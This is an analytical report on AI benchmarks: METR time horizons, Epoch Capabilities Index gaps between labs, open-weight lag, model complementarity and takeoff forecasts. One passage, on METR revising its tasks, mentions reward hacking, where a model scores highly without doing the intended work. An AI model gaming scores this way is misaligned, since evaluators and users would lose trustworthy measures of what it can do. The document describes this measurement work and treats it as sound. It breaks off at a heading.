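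The real figure would be higher, because people also fail some attempts. In the main part of METR's original suite, 286 of about 460 attempts gave a usable time. At that rate, getting 100 successful attempts at 32-hour tasks would take about 160 attempts, or more than 5,000 hours if the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones.

Measuring the horizon also takes more human time as models improve. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year, and so does the time people need to complete the same number of tasks at that length. A 27-hour task takes a person most of a working week, and a 270-hour task would take nearly seven weeks, about half the horizon's doubling time.

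This explains why METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1. Estimating a task's length costs far less than timing people on it, but the estimates can be biased. Kwa and colleagues saw this when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark whose task lengths came from annotators' estimates. The horizon appeared to double every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's tasks over the same period. They traced the difference to the easiest problems, which took contractors longer than the annotators had estimated. The low estimates made the weaker models' horizons too short, so the growth appeared too fast.

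Checking the answers is also difficult. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, together 40% of the original suite. Some only needed a new time estimate. Others had confusing instructions or scoring errors, or allowed reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended work. METR's staff also review suspicious runs by hand before publishing a result.

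Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the shortage is a general problem. In their model, how well an item separates the best models depends on its difficulty, b, the ability of those models, c, and how far the item has leaked or companies have trained for it, z:

discriminating power = φ(b − c) × (1 − z)

Like Fisher information, the function φ is largest when an item's difficulty equals the model's ability, so a benchmark needs new, harder items as models improve. An item that companies' training has made half predictable (z = 0.5) loses half its value, even if its difficulty is ideal.

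Only experts can write the hardest items, because the writer must anticipate what will still be difficult for a model that has solved almost everything else, and find questions with answers that other experts will accept. Hiring ten times as many ordinary annotators doesn't help much. Esposito and Zhang therefore assume that the cost of an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty. This is true of timing people on tasks if difficulty is the logarithm of working time, since each equal step in difficulty then multiplies the hours, and therefore the cost, by the same factor. For writing questions, the assumption is plausible but harder to test.

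They also argue that private companies will spend too little on good benchmarks, because everybody benefits from reliable scores but the producer collects only part of the value. A producer that collects a fifth of the value will stop investing when another dollar would still bring society five dollars of benefit. They propose full or partial public funding. The questions would be secret and regularly replaced, but the procedures would be open so that outsiders could still judge the quality of the test.

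### Whether a few long tasks drive the result

The METR graph, which plots models' time horizons against their release dates, has been unusually influential for a benchmark. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the forecasters of the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Critics reply that the latest points depend on a handful of long tasks, and that the lengths of most of these tasks were guessed.

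METR accepts this for individual models, as its wide intervals and its 16-hour warning show, but is more confident in the trend. All the models take the same tasks, so if a suite has unusually easy ones, every horizon will be too long. An error that doubles every horizon moves the whole trend line up without making it steeper.

This defence is weaker for the newest models. A 20-hour task that is easy for its length raises their estimates but hardly affects GPT-4's, because GPT-4 would fail it anyway, so the error makes the trend line steeper. The shorter doubling times in version 1.1 show how much the choice of tasks can matter.

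*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, supports METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. It accounted for people's failed attempts and for tasks with few or no successful ones.

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Intervals for the horizons widen by 14% |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
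| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Any of the variations tested | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

Counting failures raises the horizons because the people who finish a hard task tend to be the faster ones. The average time would be longer if everyone had worked until they succeeded.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If it had, the long tasks would appear shorter than they are for a typical professional, so the newest models' horizons would be too low and progress would be faster than METR's figures suggest. If METR's staff overestimated the longest tasks when guessing their lengths, the horizons could instead be too high. Even so, an error of a factor of two in the latest horizon equals only one doubling, or about three and a half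 months of progress at the current rate.

### Training on similar tasks

Companies could also raise their models' time horizons by training them on the kind of task that METR uses. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but a company can still make thousands of similar ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, works best when a program can check the answer, and METR's tasks had to be checkable in this way so that they could be scored automatically. A long time horizon on METR's tasks may therefore overstate what a model can do on other tasks.

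Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of this by rating their longer tasks on 16 features of messy, real-world work, such as scarce resources, unfamiliar situations and the need to coordinate in real time. Among tasks of the same length, each additional feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. Yet success rates improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. For tasks under an hour, success rates on both groups rose by about 40 percentage points in roughly two years.

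However, the tasks covered a limited range of messiness. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than eight, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. The data also predate much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning. In later work, METR found that models' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. Naam (2026) uses company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter.

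METR most recently responded by adding the open-ended tasks, which are harder to train for because nobody can check the answers automatically. Newsroom America reported that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the change but said much more work was needed. Human scoring is slow and expensive, and the judges may disagree, so these tasks are unlikely to provide the hundreds of results needed to estimate a horizon precisely.

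### Tasks that take weeks or months

Even unlimited money for long tasks might not extend the scale indefinitely, because METR counts only work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, and a model with a horizon of a few hours could do most of them. Debugging a complex system for a day counts as a single long task, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

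Cotra suspects that few tasks are truly a year long in this sense. Teams usually divide large software projects into parts and write down how the parts fit together. If this worked perfectly, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could together complete projects of any size, so a horizon measured in months would no longer describe a limit on what they can do. Cotra thinks it probably won't work perfectly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

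The length of task that agents can complete also depends on how precisely the work is specified. By March 2026, agents had made considerable progress on very precisely specified projects that would take one person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. Their horizons on METR's less precisely specified tasks were still measured in hours. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed rating tasks by how much calendar time a large team would need to finish them. On that scale, a project that a hundred people could finish in a week would count as a week's work, even if one person would need two years.

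## How far apart the leading models are

Equal scores are good evidence that two models are equally capable only if the test could have shown a difference. A tie at 45% on a large, accurately graded test meets that condition, but a tie at 97% or 2% does not.

Slay the Spire, a video game in which the player builds a deck of cards and fights with it, has produced all three kinds of result. Epoch AI had models play it at its base and hardest settings. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models win more than 90% of runs at the base setting. At the hardest setting, two OpenAI models win about a fifth of their runs and the other models tested win almost none. The last column of the table shows how uncertain each result would be if it came from 100 runs.

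| Setting | Model | Runs won | 95% range with 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 93%–99% |
| Hardest | GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 13%–29% |
| Hardest | GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 11%–26% |
| Hardest | A model that never wins | 0% | 0%–4% |

Models that all win more than 90% of runs at the base setting can't be more than ten points apart, however different their skill. At the hardest setting, the two OpenAI models clearly outperform the rest. Their scores are nearly tied, and both are well above the floor and far below the 85% that top human players win, so the near-tie is fair evidence that they play about equally well. With 100 runs each, though, Sol could still be anywhere from 8 points worse than the other to 14 points better. The models that win almost no runs are also tied, but one of them could be much better than another.

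### The leading companies in 2026

The ECI has no maximum score, so it is better for measuring gaps between companies. This table gives the score of each company's best listed model on five dates. The first three rows come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data and the last two from its newsletters.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 156.2 | 155.0 | 154.6 | 148.2 |
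| 30 April | 161.7 | 155.9 | 154.6 | 151.0 |
| 13 August | 161.7 | 162.5 | 157.1 | 157.3 |
| 23 October | 169 | 169 | 166 | – |
| 11 November | 169 | 174 | – | – |

The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic went from about one point to six, then to one, zero and five. Google was within two points of the leader in February, seven behind in April and three behind in October. These figures don't show steady convergence. One company moves ahead with a new release and the others catch up with their next ones, so the gap depends heavily on the day of the comparison.

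The October tie between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is fairly well supported. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a 72% probability that Astra is the more capable of the two, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which was three points behind it in October. If the uncertainty about a gap follows a bell curve, a 99% probability for a three-point lead implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Astra is then probably between 1.4 points below Opus 5.5 and 2.9 points above it. With the same standard deviation, the five-point lead that Claude Fable 5.2 took in November is almost certainly real, although a new leader's score is based on few hard tests and may change.

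The lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index also changed quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 was first on 27 October and that Google's new model passed it by one point the next day. By mid-November, Fable 5.2 was first, about three points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Five of the nine tests in the index have a known number of questions. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, random variation in those five alone gives the difference between two models' totals a standard error of about 1.3 points, or somewhat less with repeated runs. Two models therefore need to be two or three points apart for the index to distinguish them. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is borderline, and Neon's one-point lead over Carbon is well within the noise.

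The top two models swap places on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields where its makers expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first but calls it bad at software engineering. In November, Anthropic therefore led clearly on the ECI and marginally on the Intelligence Index, but did not lead on GDPx.

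Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google's Argon was tied with GPT-6 Astra. The rebuilt index, which uses harder tests, put Argon seven points behind. The ECI also had Astra ahead, by three points. The two indices share some benchmarks, so their results aren't independent, but the September tie was probably due to the older tests.

### Near-ties far below the maximum

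Ceiling effects can't explain ties on tests where the best models fail more than a quarter of the tasks. The next table compares the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models of October 2026 on four such tests, using results from Artificial Analysis. The last column applies Wang's rule to a single run of each test.

| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gap | Gap needed at 95% confidence |
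|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 132 | 46% | 42% | 4 | 8 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 70 | 59% | 63% | 4 | 11 |
| CritPt, hard questions (physics) | 40 | 61% | 72% | 11 | 15 |
| HLE-Diamond (academic questions) | 1,000 | 68% | 64% | 4 | 3 |

Each model leads on two tests, but only the HLE-Diamond gap is large enough to indicate a real difference. On FrontierCode, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also scored 42%, so three models were tied about five tasks behind the leader. Running every task three times, as Artificial Analysis did, might reduce the gap needed to show a difference from eight points to six, which is still more than the four-point gap between the leader and the tied models.

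These tests are too small to detect a moderate difference between two models, but they can detect a large one. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 45% on CritPt and 37% on HLE-Diamond, 27 to 31 points behind the leader on each. The best open-weight model on FrontierCode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was 18 points behind the leader.

In October, the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored similarly on tests where scores were far enough below the ceiling to show a difference, and the best open-weight models scored well below both.

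### From points to months

A gap in points means little to most people, so analysts often convert it into time:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress. At that rate, Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is about 4.3 months, and Argon's three-point deficit in October was about 2.6 months.

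The estimated lag depends on the rate of improvement used to calculate it. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace a five-point gap would be a ten-month lag. If progress is speeding up, dividing the gap by the long-run average rate overstates the lag. The latest record, Fable 5.2's score of 174, is slight evidence of a speedup, since the trend predicted 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range from 164 to 174.

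The other common method counts the months between the day a leading model first reached the follower's score and the follower's release. On the ECI, the two methods agree for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026 with a score of 157.3. The leader, Claude Fable 5, was 5.2 points ahead, which converts to 4.4 months. GPT-5.4 Pro had passed Kimi K3's score on 5 March, 4.4 months before Kimi K3's release. For GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, converting the point gap gives 9 months and counting from the earlier date gives 7.

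Estimating a model's lag by looking back to when earlier models reached its score is sensitive to small differences, because the best score rises in jumps. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model released on 20 January 2025, had an ECI of 139.7. That was above OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini but below o1, which was 34 days old, so the lag was 34 days. On the scale used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the lag was 130 days, the time since the release of o1-preview and o1-mini. This estimate is almost four times as long because R1 just missed those two models on that scale instead of just passing them.

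Uncertainty in a single score also changes the estimated lag. Kimi K3's 90% interval on the ECI runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The lag is seven months if its score is at the bottom of that interval and less than three months if it is at the top.

Measuring the lag by looking back also ignores how far ahead the leader is now. If Fable 5.2 had scored 200 on the ECI instead of 174, the date when a leading model first reached 157 would be the same. The lag in months can therefore stay small while the gap in capability grows. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models since January 2026 have trailed by an average of four months and eight points. At a rate of 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take about seven months.

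### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka's estimate, the most recent, uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026, Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier, and Fable 5 had reached Ergo's score 177 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind and Ergo about six.

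The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when the lag was only 52 days. All three figures are correct, but they measure slightly different things.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead with 171.

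This example also shows why the rate used to convert a gap into months has to come from the same field as the gap. GLM-5.3 was 11 points behind the leaders in cybersecurity. At the general rate of 14 points a year, that is a lag of more than nine months. But the best cybersecurity score rose 14 points between March and October, or at least 22 points a year. At that rate, the lag is six months or less.

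The two estimates concern different models as well as different fields, so they don't establish that open-weight models are twice as far behind in cybersecurity as they are in general. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which appeared a week after Barry's analysis, scored 14 points higher than GLM-5.3 on the Intelligence Index. Testing Kimi on the Cyber ECI would show how much of the difference comes from the field. Mantell and Stewart add that some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests.

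The measured gap also depends on whether the tests are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models' lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. This could be because developers of open-weight models train more heavily for public benchmarks, although the private tests may differ in other ways, such as difficulty.

Old tests also make trailing models look closer to the leader than they are. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, divides recent history into eras and compares open and closed models on each era's benchmarks, with the best result set to 100. On the benchmarks of GPT-4o's era, the open model DeepSeek-V3 roughly caught up in December 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. But OpenAI had released o1 nine days earlier, and DeepSeek-V3 was more than nine points behind o1 on the ECI. It had therefore caught up with the previous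 leader but was about eight months behind the new one.

### Equal totals, different models

Two models with the same total score can be useful for different things, and a gap in total scores can come from just one type of question. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning questions in HLE-Diamond, but Opus scores 58% on the knowledge questions and Astra scores 50%. Opus's overall lead therefore comes entirely from the knowledge questions.

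Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 were one point apart on the October Intelligence Index. AA-Omniscience, one of the tests in the index, asks factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. When Carbon doesn't know the right answer, it guesses 11% of the time, compared with 50% for Opus. The published scores imply that out of 100 questions, Carbon gets about 58 right and 5 wrong and declines the other 37, while Opus gets about 65 right and 17 wrong. The difference in wrong answers would matter a great deal to a hospital. But avoiding such guesses counts for only 5% of the index, so the 39-percentage-point difference in guessing rates changes the total score by two points.

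Six models each led at least one of the nine tests in October, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 12 points behind overall. Carbon led four of the nine after its release but trailed Kimi in knowledge work.

Cost varies even more than skill. In November, Artificial Analysis had three models within a point of each other as coding agents:

| Model | Coding Agent Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
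| Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |

These scores are comparable only within one report. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon each scored four points lower than in October, presumably because the company has changed the tests since then.

The cost of reaching a given score also falls quickly. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis. A single model's score can also vary widely with its effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. That 23-point spread is almost twice the gap between Opus and Kimi, so the published ranking may not apply to a buyer who can't afford the highest setting.

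### The Capability Frontier study

*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models with similar scores differ in the questions they get right. Two models that each solve half of a test might solve the same half, in which case having both is no better than having one. If they solve opposite halves, someone who always knew which model to ask would score 100%.

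The study covered 21 models, mostly from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered every question in 16 benchmarks ten times. The main quantity is the score of a perfect selector, which sends each question to the model most likely to get it right:

selector's score = average over all questions of max(p₁, p₂, …, p₂₁)

Here p₁ is the first model's true chance of answering the question correctly, p₂ is the second model's, and so on. Nobody knows these chances exactly, and estimating them from ten runs makes the score too high. If all 21 models had a true chance of 50% on a question, the luckiest would get about 79% of its ten runs right on average, and a naive calculation would give the selector a score of 79% instead of 50%.

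Fowler and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. First, they calculated the selector's score with different numbers of runs, measured how fast it fell as the runs increased, and extrapolated to an unlimited number. Second, they used a statistical model in which every question has a difficulty and a topic, and every AI model has an aptitude for each topic. The correction lowered the average score only slightly, from 89.4% to 88.8%, but on BigCodeBench, a programming test, it lowered the score from 53.6% to 49.1%.

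After correction, the selector averaged 88.8%, compared with 82.4% for the best single model on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Perfect selector | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 94.0% | 99.0% | 83% |
| MedCalcBench (medical calculations) | 70.5% | 86.4% | 54% |
| BigCodeBench | 35.8% | 49.1% | 21% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.8% | 49.0% | 14% |
| Average of all 16 | 82.4% | 88.8% | 54% |

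The headline figure of 54% is the average percentage of errors removed across the 16 benchmarks, and near-saturated tests raise it. In this average, five points on GPQA Diamond count four times as much as 13 points on BigCodeBench. If every error counts equally, the selector removes about 36% of them.

The study's title claims that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. That figure requires ten attempts by each of the 21 models and a judge that costs nothing and always recognizes a right answer. The figure overstates what the models can do on multiple-choice tests, where 21 random guesses among four options would include the right one 99.8% of the time. With this method, the average cost in the study's table rises 55-fold, from $0.17 to $9.34.

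The 54% figure is better evidence that models with close totals have different abilities, but it is an upper limit, because no real system can identify in advance which model will succeed. In practice, GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which divides programming work between Anthropic and OpenAI models, scored two points below the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, on the Coding Agent Index at half the cost.

Fowler and colleagues also measured how consistent each model was. Their reliability score is 100% for a model that always succeeds or always fails on any given question, and 0% for one that succeeds half the time on every question. Scores ranged from 76% for GLM-4.6 to 90% for GPT-5-mini and did not correlate significantly with accuracy. GLM-4.6 and Mistral's Codestral had almost the same average accuracy, 45% and 44%, but their reliability scores were 76% and 86%. A customer who runs the same task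 every day would notice that difference, which average accuracy doesn't reflect.

### Reasons to expect real convergence

Leading laboratories are likely to end up with similar models because they train on much of the same public text, buy similar chips and read the same research. Employees who change companies also bring their knowledge of what works. A laboratory that is behind can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, and skip some of the experiments that the leader had to run.

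Public scores can't show how much each of these contributes, but they show how quickly a successful idea spreads. OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek and Google had their own by 21 January 2025, and Anthropic by 24 February. The method changed the rate of progress across the field, yet it gave its inventor a lead of only about five months. Raschka's figures for the weights of major open models are consistent with this, with lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo.

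Imitation better explains why followers stay close to the leading models than why they would match them. A distilled model learns from another model's answers to a limited set of questions, so it should do best on familiar kinds of task and worse on new ones. Kimi's uneven results fit this pattern, but they could also reflect what Moonshot chose to work on. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. The newsletter's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that closed laboratories could pull further ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users, which is hard to copy without those users.

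### Gaps that public scores miss

Public scores cover only the models that outsiders can test, so a company's best listed model may not be its best model. In April 2026, Anthropic's best entry on the general ECI was Claude Opus 4.7, almost six points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Claude Mythos Preview had no entry there, but it scored 165 on the Cyber ECI, three points above GPT-5.5. Anthropic's apparent deficit on the general ECI was therefore partly due to which of its models was listed. Google similarly gave Argon to selected users two weeks before releasing it to the public. Raschka warns that his own estimates have the same limitation, because laboratories may have reached the scores earlier with private models.

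Long, loosely defined work can also separate models that look close on benchmarks. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and writing short research articles. Each model got one attempt at each task and about as much background as a new employee would get. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first, and none of the six reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

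Eleven tasks are too few to show that Fable 5.1 and Astra are equal, and Astra has a 99% chance of being the better model according to the ECI. The difference between open and closed models is easier to believe because it agrees with the wide gaps on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond. It also suggests that a three-month lag on a general index can understate how far behind an open-weight model is on the work companies most want to delegate.

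## How the choice of measure changes takeoff forecasts

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Many forecasts of when takeoff will start and how fast it will be begin by extending a graph of past progress, and the shape of that graph depends on what its vertical axis measures.

### One series on three scales

Suppose that the best model's ability rises by exactly one logit a year, and that testers give each year's best model the same test.

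| Year | Accuracy | Ability above the test's difficulty (logits) | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 2 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 3 | 20.1 |

The yearly gains in accuracy shrink from 23 points to 15 and then 7, so progress seems to be running out. The same progress is linear in logits and exponential in odds, which multiply by 2.7 every year.

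In year 3, a forecaster wants to know when a model will score 50% on a second test that is six logits harder than the first. Such a model would score 99.75% on the first test (odds of 403 to 1). The forecaster assumes that last year's gain will repeat every year.

| Scale | Last year's gain | Forecast wait |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.2 points | 7.5 months |
| Logits | 1 logit | 3 years |
| Odds | 12.7 | 30 years |

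The example is constructed so that the right answer is three years. The straight line through accuracy reaches the goal far too early, and about two weeks later it passes 100%, which is impossible. A forecaster who noticed that the accuracy gains were shrinking could make the opposite mistake and conclude that models would level off before reaching the goal. The straight line through the odds reaches the goal much too late because the odds grow by a constant factor, not a constant amount. An exponential curve through the odds gives three years, as does a straight line through the logits.

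The same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Epoch AI's data put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 141.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.0. METR estimated their time horizons at about one hour and 12 hours, so 13 ECI points correspond to 3.6 doublings of the horizon. The best ECI score rises by 14 points a year, which at this rate would double the horizon about every three months. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. The conversion is rough because it uses only two models, but linear growth in ECI scores and exponential growth in time horizons are at least compatible.

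### Whether capability has a true scale

A deeper objection is that general capability has no correct scale. Claims that AI progress is accelerating, or that one release was a larger advance than another, need a scale on which equal intervals represent equal changes in capability, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Benchmark results alone can't provide one, because they determine the order of abilities but not the distances between them.

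Hours have a true zero and everybody understands them, but capability is probably not proportional to them. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, at about 12. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, those ten weeks would have added more of it than the whole previous history of AI. Taking the logarithm of the hours avoids this conclusion, but it also turns the exponential curve into a nearly straight line. The logarithmic scale is also uneven, given Fithian's finding that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from two to 30 minutes.

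The exponential trend could also result from measuring ability in human working time. A mathematician can multiply 7 by 8 in a second but may need a working year, about seven million times as long, to prove a theorem. Few people would call the theorem seven million times as difficult. If human working time rises exponentially with difficulty, any steady improvement in ability will look exponential when measured in hours.

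Tests also change along with the models, because benchmark designers write questions that can distinguish between the models available at the time. When companies began training models to reason at length, designers produced many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. A capability index that includes these tests gives more weight to the skills that companies were trying to improve. Progress on the index can then speed up even if AI is not improving faster across everything people want from it.

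One reply is that a scale can be useful before anyone knows what its units mean. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly, but people learned a great deal from them before physicists had a theory of temperature. By this standard, a capability scale is trustworthy if new results keep falling where the old trend predicts. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to 13 record-setting reasoning models, has predicted results fairly well. Claude Fable 5, the last of the 13, was half a point above the line in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 was about six points above it in November.

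The date when models reach a given level of ability doesn't depend on the units used to measure it. If a certain level is enough to automate programming, models will reach it on the same day whether it is scored as 180 or 5,000. Forecasters still have to know which level is enough and how the trend will continue. They can instead predict something people care about directly, such as revenue or how much faster programmers work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved toward this approach in 2026.

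### The AI Futures Project's April update

The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The first milestone the group's model forecasts is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts for this milestone earlier, giving four main reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

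| Reason | What changed |
|---|---|
| They switched to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons | The measure: METR had changed its tasks |
| They added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | The evidence: these were new models |
| They shortened the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | Both: the new tasks showed a faster trend, and the new models continued it |
| Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one | The interpretation of the measure, because Opus 4.6 was so impressive |

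A simple calculation suggests how much each change mattered. If Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a fifth of its 50% horizon, it was about 2.4 hours. Reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, would then take 11.3 doublings, or 62 months at 5.5 months per doubling. A doubling time of 4 months shortens the wait by 17 months, to 45. Lowering the requirement to one working year shortens it by another 6, to 39.

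Much of the 17 months may come from METR's new tasks. Version 1.1 shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. A proportional cut would reduce Kokotajlo's estimate from 5.5 months to 4.5, two thirds of the way to the new figure. So the new tasks alone could account for about 11 months of the 23-month reduction. Kokotajlo's median moved by only about a year and a half because the full model makes other assumptions, including that AI will speed up its own development.

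Kokotajlo and colleagues also cited evidence from outside the benchmarks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Researchers at AI companies kept predicting that AI would soon automate AI research, though the group gave those predictions only a little weight.

### New anchors in August

By August, the forecasters had decided that using time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive had "huge weaknesses". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially.

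Forecasts depend heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the one before. Suppose the horizon is 27 hours and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. If every doubling takes equally long, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, a working year, in 22 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it gets there in 17 months, and at 36 months the formula gives an infinite horizon. The two curves would be hard to tell apart in a year or two of noisy data.

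The group added two other ways to date the milestone, using revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

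Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. With these estimates, the Automated Coder arrives in 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which is May 2028. The present uplift is very uncertain, so the next table varies it and keeps the other two numbers fixed.

| Present uplift | Where it comes from | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
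| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |

METR thinks its figures are too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's employees, whose estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, may overestimate instead. The growth could still be real if they exaggerated to the same degree throughout.

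Even for a concrete quantity such as uplift, the forecast also depends on the scale, including whether one is subtracted before the trend is extended. In the survey, uplift minus one doubled about every two months, so going from an uplift of 2 to 20 would take about eight months. Uplift itself doubled about every four months, and extending that trend gives 14 months for the same increase.

Forecasts based on uplift also need a capability index. The forecasters thought the survey exaggerated the trend because Claude Mythos Preview scored above Anthropic's long-term ECI line. They corrected for this by, in effect, treating seven months of progress as a year's worth, which lengthened the doubling time from about two months to 3.5.

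All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues took as a somewhat encouraging sign. This is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent models, because the methods only set one quantity in a shared model, the effective computing power the milestone requires. The forecasters' overall medians were further apart, with Kokotajlo's at November 2027, Brendan Halstead's at January 2029 and Lifland's at January 2030.

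They described their dates as only slightly earlier than before, so the August update was mainly a change of method. For example, the model now includes the training a company must do before it can benefit from better algorithms, which lowers the chance of a very fast takeoff.

### The November update

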